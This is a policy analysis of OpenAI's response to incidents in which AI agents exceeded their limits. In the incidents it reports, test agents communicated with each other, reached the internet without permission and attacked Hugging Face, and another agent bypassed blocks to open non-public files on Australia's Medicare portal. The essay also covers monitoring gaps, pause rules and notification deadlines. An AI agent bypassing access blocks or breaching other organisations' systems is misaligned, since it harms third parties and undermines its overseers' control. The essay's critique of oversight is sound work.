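OpenAI has described only the SSC's involvement after the breach. On 21 July it said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls for its research systems, and it later said the committee was overseeing the company's review. The technical report describes the SSC's general role in one sentence and doesn't mention any committee decision about the breach.

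Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about the message board or the June alert at the time. It probably didn't, since the leaders handling the July crash didn't know about the message board. If nobody told the committee, OpenAI needs a rule that automatically sends certain incidents to it. If the committee knew and saw no reason to act, it probably needs its own technical staff instead.

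The outside investigators couldn't settle this because OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigation would cover the agents' behaviour, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The main public account of what staff decided in May, June and July therefore comes from OpenAI, whose decisions are in question.

### OpenAI's explanation and its critics'

In its technical report, OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the test's tasks seem to have been impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work. The company also acknowledges mistakes in how it handled the warnings. The report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

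Not For Private Gain argues that the breach was foreseeable and avoidable, citing the decisions to let the test continue on 27 June and to restart cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI had also stressed the importance of monitoring models used inside the company, but its tools for monitoring models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

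The critics have the stronger case that there was enough warning. OpenAI had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission more than six weeks before the attack. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, so it wasn't rare for agents to exceed their limits, even if an attack on this scale was. But the responders in June weren't necessarily careless, because they saw agents misbehaving inside a network built to contain them and had no example of such agents attacking another company.

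Several groups wanted someone other than OpenAI to investigate. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that OpenAI hadn't published the relevant logs and called for hearings and a full investigation. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation. Neither letter obliged OpenAI to do anything. The Alabama attorney general's office went further and subpoenaed the company, Axios reported, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

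Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's technical report also leaves out the exact instructions the company gave the agents. A reviewer with a right to the original records could have asked for those instructions.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most important change to its incident procedures makes pausing the default response to the most severe alerts. When its monitoring raises one, the system now pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. The agents really were moving through the network, so the alert was not a false positive, and under the new rule staff would probably have stopped the test, provided the system ranked the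 alert among the most severe.

OpenAI is also building tools to shut down a test if the staff it pages don't respond. These would cover cases where the person with the power to decide is asleep, which written procedures often omit.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This test probably overstates how well the monitoring works, since OpenAI improved it using what it learned from the incident. It may do worse on other kinds of behaviour.

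OpenAI also promised a protocol for escalating cases in which models act against their developers' intentions. It will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run or approve restarting it. The protocol should cover problems that employees notice as well as automated alerts, so it would have given the team that saw the message board in May somewhere to report what it saw. OpenAI has described these plans only in outline.

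None of this clearly gives a dissenting employee a right to demand a review. The 30-minute rule starts with an alert from the monitoring system. If an engineer thinks a test is dangerous and the system hasn't flagged it, she depends on the judgment of the people who receive her report. OpenAI also hasn't said whether the SSC must hear about a severe alert, or whether the person who approves a restart must be independent of the team that wants one.

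### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, nine days before the on-call staff let ExploitGym continue, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model, to research public spending on medicine. The agent bypassed blocks on some of its requests to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

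Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the Medicare incident at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the company searched the records of billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face breach, and that its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to a public inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day, so nobody read it until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days.

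ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the breach and giving notice of it to "validating and investigating the facts". In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave an Australian parliamentary inquiry the same reason but admitted that its response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to notify people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, Information Age reports.

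A right to demand a review would have been useless in June and July, because nobody knew there was anything to review. From 12 August, a member of the security team could have demanded a review under a rule like the model clause, but the decision wouldn't have been due until 31 August. SB 53 wouldn't have helped her much, because a break-in that exposed health statistics falls far short of the catastrophic harm the law covers.

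### What a fixed deadline would have changed

A notification deadline applies even when nobody at the company objects to waiting. The EU's limit for reporting personal data breaches to regulators is 72 hours from discovery. If the same limit had applied to this incident, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did. SB 53's 15-day limit would have required notice by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent it.

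But 55 of the 84 days between the break-in and the email passed before the date by which OpenAI had documented the incident. Only better monitoring or a duty to check test records regularly could have shortened that period, because a deadline that starts at discovery does not speed up discovery.

Earlier notice would still have been worthwhile. Services Australia began checking the weakness in its portal on 14 September, and with earlier notice it could have started about a month sooner. Until the checks began, anyone else who found the weakness might have used it.

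The deadline should run from when staff have reasonable grounds to suspect that an agent has entered someone else's system. If it ran from when the company confirmed the facts, OpenAI could have argued that it was still confirming them in September. The first notice could be short, with details to follow, as Kwon now recommends.

The rule should also name a recipient who will read the notice promptly. Services Australia reported the incident to the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days after OpenAI's email, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A copy sent straight to the centre would have avoided that delay.

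OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents on 16 September. According to Tom's Hardware, it puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", where the company intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". Security is a good reason not to publicise a weakness before its owner has fixed it, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner. "As soon as possible" is also not a fixed deadline, and OpenAI might have described the timing of its notice to Australia the same way.

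The Australian government is considering a mandatory reporting regime for AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one. Services Australia's record suggests that a deadline alone may not ensure prompt reporting. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, the agency reported 165 breaches of personal data to the privacy regulator. It took 50 days or more to report 117 of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. An internal audit in 2023 found that it wasn't completing its assessments of breaches within the 30 days the law allows. An AI reporting law would therefore need a penalty for late notice. It should also make the developer state when its staff first suspected the incident, so the regulator can tell whether the notice was late.
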